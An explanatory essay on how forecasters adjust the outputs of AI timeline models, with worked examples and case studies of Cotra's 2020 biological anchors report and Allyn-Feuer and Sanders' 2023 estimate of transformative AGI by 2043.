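# Judgmental adjustments to the outputs of AI timeline models

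## What timeline models produce and how forecasters adjust them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the coding work at a leading AI company. A timeline model is an explicit calculation that turns assumptions about computing power, algorithms or test scores into a probability distribution over possible dates for that milestone. The model output is this distribution before anyone alters it by judgment. Forecasters seldom adopt it as their own view. They shift it later or earlier, or widen it, because the calculation omits something or may be wrong, and the resulting distribution is their all-things-considered forecast. A judgmental adjustment is any change that a forecaster makes to a model's inputs, weights or output by judgment rather than by the model's own rules. Informal names for it include "haircut" and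 "fudge factor".

Many timeline models are based on effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train an AI system multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute. If a company trains with ten times as much compute as before and its algorithms have become three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. The modeller estimates how much effective compute the milestone needs, projects how fast the leading company's supply will grow, and takes the date when supply meets the requirement as the forecast. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report based the requirement on comparisons with the human brain. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, bases it on a trend in time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that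 an AI completes at a stated success rate.

Tom Davidson's 2021 model, which the research institute Epoch AI explained in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), treats each year of AI research as a trial that could have produced artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do almost everything) but did not. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate probabilities from such a record, puts the chance of success on the next trial at (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). After 65 failures between 1956 and 2021, the rule gives a 1/67 chance, or about 1.5%, for the following year. But it would also have given the field's founders an absurd 50% chance of success in their first year. Davidson replaced that starting figure with one drawn from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before, using ambitious technologies and mathematical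 conjectures. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%.

### An invented example

As an illustration, if a milestone needed 10,000 times the effective compute of today's best system, and effective compute grew tenfold each year, the milestone would be four years away.

Nobody knows either figure exactly, so the modeller enters each as a range with an 80% chance of containing the true value. Here the ranges are two to eight factors of ten still to go, and growth of half a factor to two factors of ten a year. Both distributions are lognormal, so the true value is as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value at random from each distribution independently, divides the distance left by the growth rate, records the resulting date, and repeats this many thousands of times. Half of the runs reach the milestone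 within 4 years, which is the median. A tenth reach it within 1.5 years (the 10th percentile) and nine-tenths within 10.7 years (the 90th percentile). The 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller re-runs the model with changed inputs to see how far the output moves. Here, halving the growth rate doubles the time to every forecast date. But the runs differ only in the two quantities the modeller chose to vary, so none includes a war, a chip shortage, or a world in which more effective compute does not produce the ability in question. The 80% interval measures the uncertainty inside the model, and extra runs cannot show how much lies outside it.

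Published models have the same structure with more inputs. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that does an AI company's coding far faster and cheaper than its best human coders. One input was the time horizon that such a system would need. Eli Lifland entered ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic entered a month and a half, with an interval from 16 to 4,000 working hours. Both simulations nevertheless gave a median of 2027 and differed only in the late tail, with 90th percentiles of 2039 for Lifland and 2033 for Jurkovic. Inputs with such wide intervals are largely opinion. The AI Futures Project wrote that data support only some of the parameter values in its own later model and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

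### Where judgment enters

A forecaster can shade a parameter, which means moving an input away from its measured value before the model runs. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project used the leading AI company's revenue in one of its methods for estimating a milestone date. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the modellers entered five- to sevenfold growth because they expected a slowdown. A reader who looks only at the output cannot see this adjustment. Some inputs have no measured value. For its *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, Epoch AI used an internal poll to estimate how quickly trained human judges can tell real text from a model's text. The 15th and 85th percentiles of that input were 9.84 and 290, a thirtyfold spread.

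Forecasters who combine several models have to judge how much weight to give each. In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed the main timeline models and asked its staff how far they trusted each one. Cotra's brain-based model received an average weight of 0.50, though individual weights included 0.42, 0.76 and 0.83. Davidson's received 0.28, and three other models shared the rest. Cotra's model had a median of 2052 and Davidson's a median beyond 2100, while the weighted average of all five had a median of 2089. The reviewers warned that the combined date was sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the averaging method, which forecasters also have to choose.

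The most direct adjustment is to change the model's output. A forecaster can shift the median, as Lifland did in December 2025 when he moved his own from late 2030 to mid-2032. A forecaster can also keep the median and widen the tails, as Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo did with the same model because he wanted more probability both on the next year and on a wait of decades.

A survival factor is the probability of avoiding one event that could derail AI progress. If the chances of avoiding a major war and avoiding a severe chip shortage are both 0.9, the forecaster multiplies the model's probability by 0.81. This is correct only if each factor is the probability of avoiding a hazard given that the hazards already counted have been avoided. Otherwise, a war that causes a chip shortage counts twice. The method also treats every derailment as a cancellation, although many would only delay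 the milestone. In *Updating my AI timelines*, a 2022 post, Matthew Barnett cut the delay he expected from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10, a change that does not translate naturally into a survival factor.

Forecasters may instead state a condition and leave the model's output unadjusted. Lifland and Jurkovic stated at the top of their forecast that they assumed no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no significant disruption of supply chains. A condition makes clear what the number covers, but readers must then estimate for themselves the probability that the condition holds. One commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out that if regulation were to delay progress by 20 years, every conditional forecast would look poor in hindsight for having left out one of the largest factors. Conditions can also be vague. In 2026 the AI Futures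 Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary material had implied the opposite, though some of its forecasters had already been making the new assumption.

Applied one at a time to the invented model, the adjustments have these effects (dates in years from now):

| Adjustment | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance within 4 years |
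|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model output) | 1.5 | 4.0 | 10.7 | 50% |
| Growth shaded from 1 factor of ten a year to 0.8 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 13.3 | 39% |
| Half the weight to a second model with every date twice as far off | 1.9 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 34% |
| Every date one year later | 2.5 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 35% |
| Same median, wider tails | 1.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 50% |
| Survival factor of 0.8 | 1.7 | 5.1 | never | 40% |

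Reporting only a new median leaves out most of what an adjustment changes. Lowering the assumed growth, adding a year and applying the survival factor all put the median at about five years, but the three forecasts give different probabilities for the next two years and for the far future. With the survival factor, the total probability never exceeds 80%, so that forecast has no 90th percentile.

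### Allowing for a model that is wrong

A war or a chip shortage is something a modeller could in principle add. It is harder to allow for the chance that the calculation itself is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the logic for physical catastrophes, with the safety of the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. When an expert calculates the probability of an event, they argued, the figure holds only on the assumption that the expert's argument is sound. The probability that a reader should want follows from the axioms of probability:

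P(X) = P(X | model sound) × P(model sound) + P(X | model unsound) × P(model unsound)

In one example, a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

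For a timeline, let X be the arrival of the milestone by a given date. Suppose the invented model gives a 0.5 chance of arrival within four years, the forecaster thinks the model is 80% likely to be right, and the chance is 0.1 if the model is wrong. Then P(X) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42.

The 0.1 matters as much as the 0.8, although discussions of how far to trust a model mostly focus on the 0.8. Replacing the 0.1 with 0.7 gives 0.54, which is higher than the model's own 0.50, so in this case doubting the model brings the milestone nearer. With trust fixed at 80%, the answer can lie anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60, depending only on the second forecast. A timeline model does not supply its own second forecast, because that forecast is for the case in which the model has failed. A forecaster could borrow one from a different model, such as Davidson's, but that model may be unsound too.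 Applying the table's survival factor of 0.8 is equivalent to setting the second forecast to zero.

Later percentiles depend even more on the second forecast. Suppose it gives a 10% chance within 4 years and reaches 50% only after 40 years. The adjusted median moves only from 4 years to 4.8, but the 90th percentile moves from 10.7 years to about 41. By then almost every run of the model has reached the milestone, which accounts for 80 points of probability, so the last 10 have to come from the second forecast. Late percentiles in an all-things-considered forecast may therefore depend very little on the underlying model.

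Ord and colleagues thought the correction mattered mainly for tiny probabilities. For a moderate one, they expected a difference on the order of 10% versus 10.001%. That holds when an argument has perhaps a one in a thousand chance of failing, but timeline forecasters trust their models far less. Barnett allowed a 15% chance of being fundamentally wrong. In 2026, Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, had a model that gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 (an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding). He thought this was too confident and cut it to 60%. If the formula accounts for the whole cut, his trust in the model was at most 86%, and it was that high only if he thought arrival by 2030 was impossible if the model was wrong. The cut fits equally well with 80% trust in the model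 and a 20% forecast if it is wrong, or with 50% trust and a 50% forecast. Halstead listed factors that the model leaves out, including unknown unknowns that should push the median later, but he gave neither his trust in the model nor his forecast if it is wrong.

Ord and colleagues also split soundness into parts that are easier to estimate, asking whether the background theory is adequate, whether the specific model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculation is correct. In a timeline model, the theory might be that more effective compute reliably brings more ability, the model a particular growth curve, and the calculation the code. If the probabilities for the three parts were, to invent figures, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.99, the probability that all three are sound would be about 0.8. Calculation errors have something like a base rate, though nobody has a comparable count for inadequate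 theories. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of real-world spreadsheets, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of statistical results were flawed. These figures include errors of any size, most of them presumably harmless. In a timeline model, a bug in Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 code shifted the median by about nine months.

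### The case for adjusting and the case against

The argument for adjusting a model's output is that every model leaves something out, and a forecaster who publishes the raw output as their own view is also making a judgment, that the omissions deserve no weight. Lifland's dates were longer than the model's because he expected it to contain undiscovered mistakes and thought that a shortage of training data, which it did not represent, could slow progress. He also pointed to his record. In 2025 his all-things-considered median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while a model gave December 2028. He later judged 2030 the better figure, but this is weak evidence because he was assessing his own forecast before the milestone had arrived. Epoch AI's review provides a different kind of support for adjusting. Forecasts that individuals and groups made without an explicit model had a combined median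 of 2045, compared with 2089 for the models. The reviewers inferred that these forecasters were using a good deal of information that no model contained, but could not tell whether they rejected the models' methods or only preferred other inputs.

The objection to adjusting is that an adjustment has no arithmetic limit. A forecaster who can add one year can add ten, so an adjustment without a stated reason can produce any date, and that date then seems as precise as a model output, though the model did not generate it. This can happen without bad faith. Ord and colleagues describe expectation bias, the tendency to reach the desired answer instead of the correct one, and think it most likely where several imperfect models compete and none is easy to improve, as with AI timelines. Double counting is a milder failure. One of Lifland and Jurkovic's models already contained an allowance for unknown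 unknowns, 5.5 months in Lifland's version, and Lifland then lengthened his overall forecast for unknown unknowns again. The two allowances may cover different things, but that is hard to check because they share a label.

I find the objection stronger against unexplained adjustments than against adjustment as such.

 The following five questions separate the two.

1. Does the forecaster give the size of the adjustment and the reason for it? "Two years later, because the model omits data shortages" is open to argument in a way that "somewhat later, to be safe" is not.
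2. Does a base rate support the size? A factor for war can be compared with the frequency of wars, and an allowance for model error with how far earlier models of the same type missed. Base rates need judgment too. Epoch AI's account of Davidson's model stresses that the choice of comparison cases makes a large difference to the result.
3. Does the forecaster show the output with and without the adjustment? Lifland and Jurkovic printed the two side by side, so a reader can see that Lifland's median moved from 2027 or 2028, depending on the model, to 2030. Shaded inputs usually fail here, because few modellers also publish a run with the unshaded value.
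4. Did the forecaster fix the adjustment before seeing the result? The AI Futures Project conceded in 2026 that its members might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. They reported doing their best not to look at results while choosing parameters, with the exception that Lifland had seen the output of a simplified model before he set some of his.
5. Can anyone score it? That takes a milestone defined well enough to settle, a date near enough to arrive, and separate probabilities for the model output and the adjusted forecast, so that a scoring rule (a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known) can show which of them did better.

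## Cotra's 2020 report and its slowed estimate of algorithmic progress

In her 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra used her judgment to lower her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. She named the measurement she started from, explained why she departed from it, and published her final values, which can be compared with later data.

Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (2022), the foundation asked her in 2020 to report on when human-level AI would arrive. She posted the result as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) and asked readers not to share its main charts on social media. She wrote that most of her effort so far had gone into the structure and that the numbers were "very much in flux". The conclusions did not yet represent the foundation's institutional view.

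### How the report reaches a date

The milestone is transformative AI, which means roughly an AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Cotra assumed that it arrives once somebody can afford to train it. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs). GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. The calculation compares two quantities for each future year:

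compute available = spending on a training run × FLOP per dollar

compute required = requirement with 2020 algorithms ÷ gain from better algorithms since 2020

The model has four inputs: the compute needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, the pace of algorithmic progress, the price of compute and the growth in spending.

Forecasters had compared computers with brains before Cotra. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method to Hans Moravec, who estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs. In 1988 he predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra asked instead how much compute it would take to train something like a brain.

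Cotra based the training requirement on six biological comparisons, called "anchors." The lifetime anchor is the computation one human brain performs while growing up. Three anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain and differ in the length of the tasks it must learn, from seconds to years, because longer tasks take more compute to train on. The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. Cotra's weighted combination of the anchors gave a median of about 2050.

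The anchors drew most of the ridicule, but they may have mattered less than they seem to. Alexander's second review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that a model with only the middle one, a brain-like network trained on tasks of hours to days, gives nearly the same date. One reply objected that a forecast is not sound just because its absurd extremes offset each other, and that the extremes should have raised doubts about whatever produced the middle. That is a fair worry about the method, but it does not explain why the date came out too late. Alexander looked to algorithmic progress to explain that.

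### The measured rate and the shaded one

Cotra wrote that she had done very little research into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on the other three inputs. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They took six open-source image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, each among the best of its time, and trained each one until it matched the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 network. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across all six, the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

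Cotra had two other estimates of algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown also cited commercial software for solving mixed integer programs, a type of optimization problem. The software's solving time on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. A 2013 study by Grace covered six further domains. Cotra did not examine it in detail because most of its data predated modern neural networks, and she relied on a colleague's reading that it implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

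She then argued that these figures probably overstate progress towards transformative AI. The benchmarks are narrow and well defined, and large groups of researchers can optimize for them directly. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so any savings must come indirectly, from techniques that people developed for other purposes. Halving the cost of training one might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She therefore lengthened the halving times, while noting "massive room for judgment" over whether to lengthen them and by how much. She added that some readers would think it more reasonable to shorten them.

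| Anchor | Median FLOP required, 2020 algorithms | Halving time | Gain per year | Median FLOP required by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 1.2x | 10²⁶ |
| Brain-like network, short tasks | 10³¹ | 3 years | 1.3x | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1.3x | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Brain-like network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1.4x | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Brain-like network, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 1.4x | 10³⁴ |
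| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 1.4x | 10³⁶ |

Cotra multiplied the measured halving time of 16 months by 1.5 for three anchors, by 2.25 for two and by about 2.6 for the lifetime anchor. Without this adjustment, the gain would have been 1.7x a year.

Cotra's three arguments support slowing the estimate, but they don't establish whether the halving time should be two years, three years or 20 months. As a rough check, the slowest halving time in the evidence she cited was 36 months, so her values of two and three years fall within the range, but the 42 months she used for the lifetime anchor does not. All her values are slower than the AlexNet measurement, although the optimization software had improved even faster. Readers who disagreed could change the inputs, because Cotra released the model as Python code, and they could see other people's values on the forecasting platform Elicit.

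### The later check

In 2025 John Crox compared Tom Davidson's 2023 update of this approach with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020, and Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra. Cotra and Davidson had both come close on the growth of spending and the price of compute, but they had left out the lengthening of training runs. Their large error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander gives the assumed rate as about 1.3x a year, which is between Cotra's values for different anchors, and the measured rate as 3.0x.

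A gain of 3.0x a year corresponds to a halving time of less than eight months. Because the gains compound, logarithms are the fair way to divide the error. The natural logarithm of the annual gain is 1.10 at 3.0x, 0.52 at a 16-month halving time and 0.26 at 1.3x, so the whole gap is 0.84. Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for 0.26 of it (0.52 minus 0.26), or about 30%, and the choice of AlexNet as the benchmark accounts for the other 70%. The adjustment's share is 23% for anchors with a two-year halving time and 36% for the lifetime anchor.

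Most of the error would have remained even if Cotra had used the AlexNet figure without adjusting it. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress can differ tenfold between an easy task and a hard one. By 2019 AlexNet's performance was an easy target, and researchers had already found most of the simple efficiency gains, whereas the most advanced systems still had plenty of room for improvement. Cotra correctly suspected that a fixed benchmark would mislead her. She expected it to overstate progress because people optimize for benchmarks, but the easy target understated progress by more.

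Alexander also gives the measured growth of effective compute as 10.7x a year, from 3.6x more physical compute and 3.0x better algorithms. He writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6x, but this is probably a slip, since that is the measured growth of physical compute alone. Crox put the growth in Davidson's original interactive model at about 2.5x a year, and the updated figure at about 12x.

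The corrected date near 2030 also needs care, because Crox obtained it from Davidson's model. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson had added the work that AI systems do on hardware and software research before they match humans at everything, which brings dates forward. His model originally put the full automation of the economy at around 2040. Crox made two changes:

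- He entered Epoch AI's growth rates, which on their own moved the date to late 2034.
- He cut the compute that full automation requires from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², which on its own moved the date to 2032.

Both changes together gave late 2028. The figure of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, dated 2026, 2027–28 and 2035.

Only the growth rates are measurements. Crox lowered the requirement because he judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, within a range of 1 to 10%, an estimate he admitted was hard to ground in data. He also used his judgment to slow the future growth of compute and algorithms in his scenarios, because he expected companies to run into financial limits. Alexander's summary says that Epoch AI's numbers move Davidson's model to 2030, which attributes to the measurements about twice the shift they produced.

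### A ceiling on progress

Alexander also claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. But her table contains a second judgment that conflicts with this claim, a limit on how far the compute requirement could ever fall. The limit is a factor of about 100 for the lifetime anchor, 1,000 for medium tasks and 100,000 for evolution. If algorithmic progress had run at 3.0x a year since 2020, it would reach the 1,000-fold limit in a little over six years, by about the end of 2026, although Cotra meant that limit to last until 2100.

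A rough calculation for the medium-task anchor shows how much the ceiling matters. The anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about 11.5 factors of ten more than the compute that trained GPT-3. The table gives the year in which supply would meet this requirement if physical compute grew by 3.6x a year, as measured, or by 2x, an invented figure for a slowdown in spending. The calculation stops algorithmic gains abruptly at a thousandfold. The report used whole distributions instead, so only the differences between the dates are informative.

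| Algorithmic progress | Compute 3.6x, ceiling | Compute 3.6x, no ceiling | Compute 2x, ceiling | Compute 2x, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x a year (Cotra's value) | 2036 | 2036 | 2048 | 2045 |
| 1.7x a year (AlexNet) | 2035 | 2035 | 2048 | 2042 |
| 3.0x a year (Epoch AI) | 2035 | 2031 | 2048 | 2035 |

With the ceiling on algorithmic progress in place, more than doubling the rate of progress changes the forecast date by a year or not at all, because progress reaches the same limit sooner and physical compute still has to cover the rest. Without the ceiling, the same correction brings the date forward by 5 years in one case and 10 in the other. Correcting Cotra's forecast would therefore have required changing both the halving time and the ceiling. Unlike the halving time, the ceiling was not adjusted from a measurement.

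A more favourable reading of Cotra's estimate is that her ceiling applied to efficiency gains in training a transformative model, while Epoch AI measures gains in the models that companies actually build. Gains on today's language models might not carry over in full to a system that can do everything. Cotra gave this argument for slowing her estimate, and it will stay untested until somebody trains such a system.

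### Uncertainty in the corrected figure

Epoch AI's 3.0x is also an estimate, and critics argue that its method overstates progress by confusing more efficient ways of running existing models with improvements in new, larger ones. Because of this criticism, Crox used 1.5x a year in his conservative scenario. Some efficiency gains also depend on fine adjustments to one family of models and do not transfer to the next.

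Other considerations suggest faster progress. The transformer, the design behind current language models, beats older designs at today's scale but loses to them at small scale, so a comparison at a low, fixed level of performance misses part of its advantage. Crox also said that the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 might have raised the rate to 10x a year or more, though this was not a measurement.

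Whether Cotra was right to slow her estimate depends on where in this range the true rate lies. If it is 3.0x a year, the AlexNet rate of 1.7x was already too slow, and she adjusted it in the wrong direction. If it is 10x, her adjustment accounts for only about 13% of the error, and almost all of the error comes from the benchmark. If it is 1.5x, she was right to slow the AlexNet rate, and her two-year halving time was nearly correct. The case against her is strongest near 3.0x, but Crox's model gives that figure less independent support than it may seem to, because he raised the assumed growth of research inputs until the model gave 3x a year.

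### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, criticized the whole approach in late 2021. He doubted that anyone could use biological quantities to estimate how much compute an AI would need, because engineers do not build AI the way evolution built brains. He also expected new ideas to invalidate the calculation. If current methods would reach the milestone only in the 2050s, people would search hard for better ones and probably find some before then. The milestone could therefore come early either because existing methods improved faster than expected or because better ones replaced them.

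Alexander judged in 2026 that the replacement Yudkowsky had in mind had not appeared, since progress still tracked compute fairly smoothly, but that Yudkowsky's conclusion had held up because existing methods succeeded sooner. The reply to Alexander disputed this, counting the shift to models that use far more compute on each answer as the sort of change Yudkowsky meant, since it altered how ability grows with training compute. Either way, a forecaster who accepted Yudkowsky's argument in 2021 would have known to move the date earlier but would have had to guess by how much.

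Holden Karnofsky, a leader of Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky in December 2021. He called the report the biggest input into his thinking on timelines, apart from his trust in other people's views. He argued that most of Yudkowsky's criticism addressed assumptions Cotra had not made about how transformative AI would come about and how her compute estimates related to an all-things-considered forecast. This defence works for a reader who adjusts the report's output, but it leaves open how large the adjustment should be.

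Adjustments to the model's output could be very large. In the XPT, a forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong track records estimated two of the model's inputs, the price of compute and the growth of spending. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra's model with those inputs gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The median forecaster, asked directly, gave 3.75%. If doubt about the model explains the whole difference, the formula of Ord and colleagues caps the forecasters' trust in it at about 11%, a level reached only if they thought the milestone impossible by 2070 whenever the model is wrong. After an adjustment this large, the model has almost no influence on the forecast.

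The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to identifying the actual fault. His main objection was that Cotra's model amounted to a single assumption, that computing power would keep getting cheaper in line with Moore's law (the long-running doubling of transistors on a chip). With enough cheap compute, even a simulation of evolution becomes affordable. Alexander thinks this objection was misplaced, because the industry seems on course to reach AGI before the trend breaks. But Nostalgebraist also briefly noted that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers and on the input Cotra had studied least, and he complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

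A sensitivity analysis is supposed to catch this. Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and gave readers tools to vary them, yet she put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, attributed the overconfidence to her use of single values, rather than distributions, for the pace of algorithms and of compute prices. Alexander agrees that distributions might have flagged algorithmic progress as crucial. But distributions alone would not have been enough, because a range covering all the evidence she cited, 13 to 36 months, reaches only 1.9x a year. To include 3.0x, Cotra would have had to use her judgment to widen the range beyond anything anyone had measured.

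### Error or conformity

In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040. She attributed the change mainly to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" and much less to events.

A reader of Alexander's 2026 review suggested that social pressure may have more or less fixed the date in advance, and that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have changed another input to keep the result respectable. The reader accused her of ordinary motivated reasoning, not deceit, and found it suspicious that her revision went the same way as opinion around her when no event had forced it. The reader acknowledged that the suspicion is weakened by the fact that Cotra revised before the release of ChatGPT, the event that did most to shift opinion.

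Alexander replied that he believed the charge less after looking into it. He argued that Hernandez and Brown's study was the only usable one at the time, so Cotra had little freedom over this input, and that everything else in the model was more or less correct. He added that even if she had adjusted the figure towards faster progress, her date would still have been far too late.

That last claim is too strong about the rate. For two anchors, Cotra multiplied the 16-month halving time by 2.25. Dividing by 2.25 instead would have given about 7 months, a gain of 3.2x a year, which is slightly above Epoch AI's figure. An adjustment of the same size in the other direction would therefore have removed the error. Her ceiling on total progress, which she also chose, could still have kept the date late. The reader made a similar point about the 2022 revision, which listed about five changes that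 shortened her timeline, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress. If other changes could remove ten years, the original model could be adjusted more than Alexander allowed.

Daniel Kokotajlo's experience supports the same conclusion. He called the report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines and recommended starting from its framework and changing the inputs. He recalls setting each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time to the value he thought more accurate, and getting a median of around 2030. A critic later asked why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, he did not admit that the intuition came first and the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions. He granted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe, and said he accepted a central role for intuition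 in his own work.

The model could have been tuned, but that does not show that Cotra tuned it. The strongest evidence for an honest error is that she told readers that the input with the most room for judgment was the one she had studied least, and that they might reasonably adjust it in the other direction. Someone protecting a preferred date would have little reason to disclose either point. Her arguments for slower progress were also plausible in 2020, when nobody had a comparable measurement for large language models.

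Yudkowsky blames Open Philanthropy for the bias more than Cotra, because an institution can choose an author who will sincerely reach a conclusion it finds comfortable. The report's candour doesn't answer this charge, which assumes that the author is sincere, but some other evidence does count against it. In the discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter with some inside knowledge agreed that the foundation's view around 2020 amounted to a median timeline of about 30 years, but did not recall any effort to promote it. The commenter said that, of the reports the foundation published, only Cotra's gave that figure. Davidson's model based on past failures gave a much later date, and his model of AI takeoff a much earlier one. If the foundation had selected authors for a comfortable date, their reports would probably have agreed more closely, although three reports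 are too few to rule out such selection.

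## A 2023 estimate that multiplies in war, regulation and pandemics

In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest that invited outsiders to change its judges' minds about AI. The judges' probabilities that AGI would exist by 1 January 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. One entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), argued for 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with several high placings in forecasting competitions. Cotra's model has no term for a war or a government ban, but the paper multiplies in five factors for the chances of avoiding these and other disruptions. It gives a reason for each factor, so a reader can remove any of them and see how much the estimate changes.

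### Ten conditions and one date

The contest defined AGI as something like an AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost or less. The two authors called this transformative AGI and set the cost at $25 an hour, including the computing, a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of the training cost. They also took the contest to require systems already working on a large scale by the deadline. An AI that is as intelligent as a person and writes well-cited papers would not count if it cost too much to run widely. They expected a good deal of progress short of this definition by 2043, and they put transformative AGI at 41% by 2100.

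If several events are each necessary and together sufficient, the probability of the whole is a chain of conditional probabilities:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Their estimate multiplies the probabilities of ten conditions. The third column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows what the 2043 estimate would be if that row's condition were certain and the other nine probabilities were unchanged.

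| Condition | By 2043 | 2043 answer if this were certain | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 0.7% | 85% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | 1.0% | not applicable |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 0.7% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 0.9% | 99% |
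| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.6% | 90% |
| AI-caused delay does not derail it | 90% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.6% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% | 98% |
| All ten | 0.4% | | 41% |

The second condition is that researchers find a way around step-by-step practice. People learn most jobs through years of trial and feedback, and faster computers do not shorten that process because each attempt follows the last. An AI chef cannot bake a hundred soufflés in succession any faster than a human can. A humanlike learner invented in the late 2030s would therefore still be in training at the deadline. If the deadline were 2100, there would be time to train it the slow way, and the condition would be unnecessary.

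Allyn-Feuer and Sanders derived the running-cost figure from two probability distributions. They estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second and gave an 80% chance that an AGI would need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more than that. They judged 2023 hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and expected it to improve at most 100-fold in 15 years. For chips and power, they listed seven equally likely levels of need, guessed the chance that industry could meet each one (98% for the smallest, under 1% for the largest), and averaged those chances to get 46%.

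### How much the survival factors matter

The probabilities of the five technical and industrial conditions multiply to about 1.1%, and the five survival factors multiply to about 0.38. Setting every survival factor to 1 therefore raises the answer from 0.4% to 1.1%. That is just enough to contradict the claim in the paper's title, but it would hardly matter to a judge whose initial estimate was 10%. Setting only the running-cost estimate to 1 would raise the answer to 2.5%, so that estimate lowers the forecast more than war, regulation, pandemics, depressions and AI-caused delay do together. On a logarithmic scale, the survival factors account for about 18% of the distance between certainty and 0.4%, and the running-cost estimate accounts for 33%.

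The paper came with an online calculator and a challenge to readers to reach 10% with it. Setting the first two conditions and all five survival factors to 100% gives only 4.4%. One way to pass 10% is to double every technical and industrial probability, capping each at 100%, and remove the two factors for deliberate slowing by humans and AIs.

The survival factors lower the estimate by more percentage points when the technical conditions are more likely. For 2043 they lower it by 0.7 of a point. For 2100 they are much milder, with a product of 0.72, but they lower it by 16 points because the technical conditions by then multiply to 57%. A reader who thought the technical conditions 80% likely by 2043 but kept the paper's derailment figures would get 30%, so those figures matter most to readers who think the technical conditions are much more likely than the paper does.

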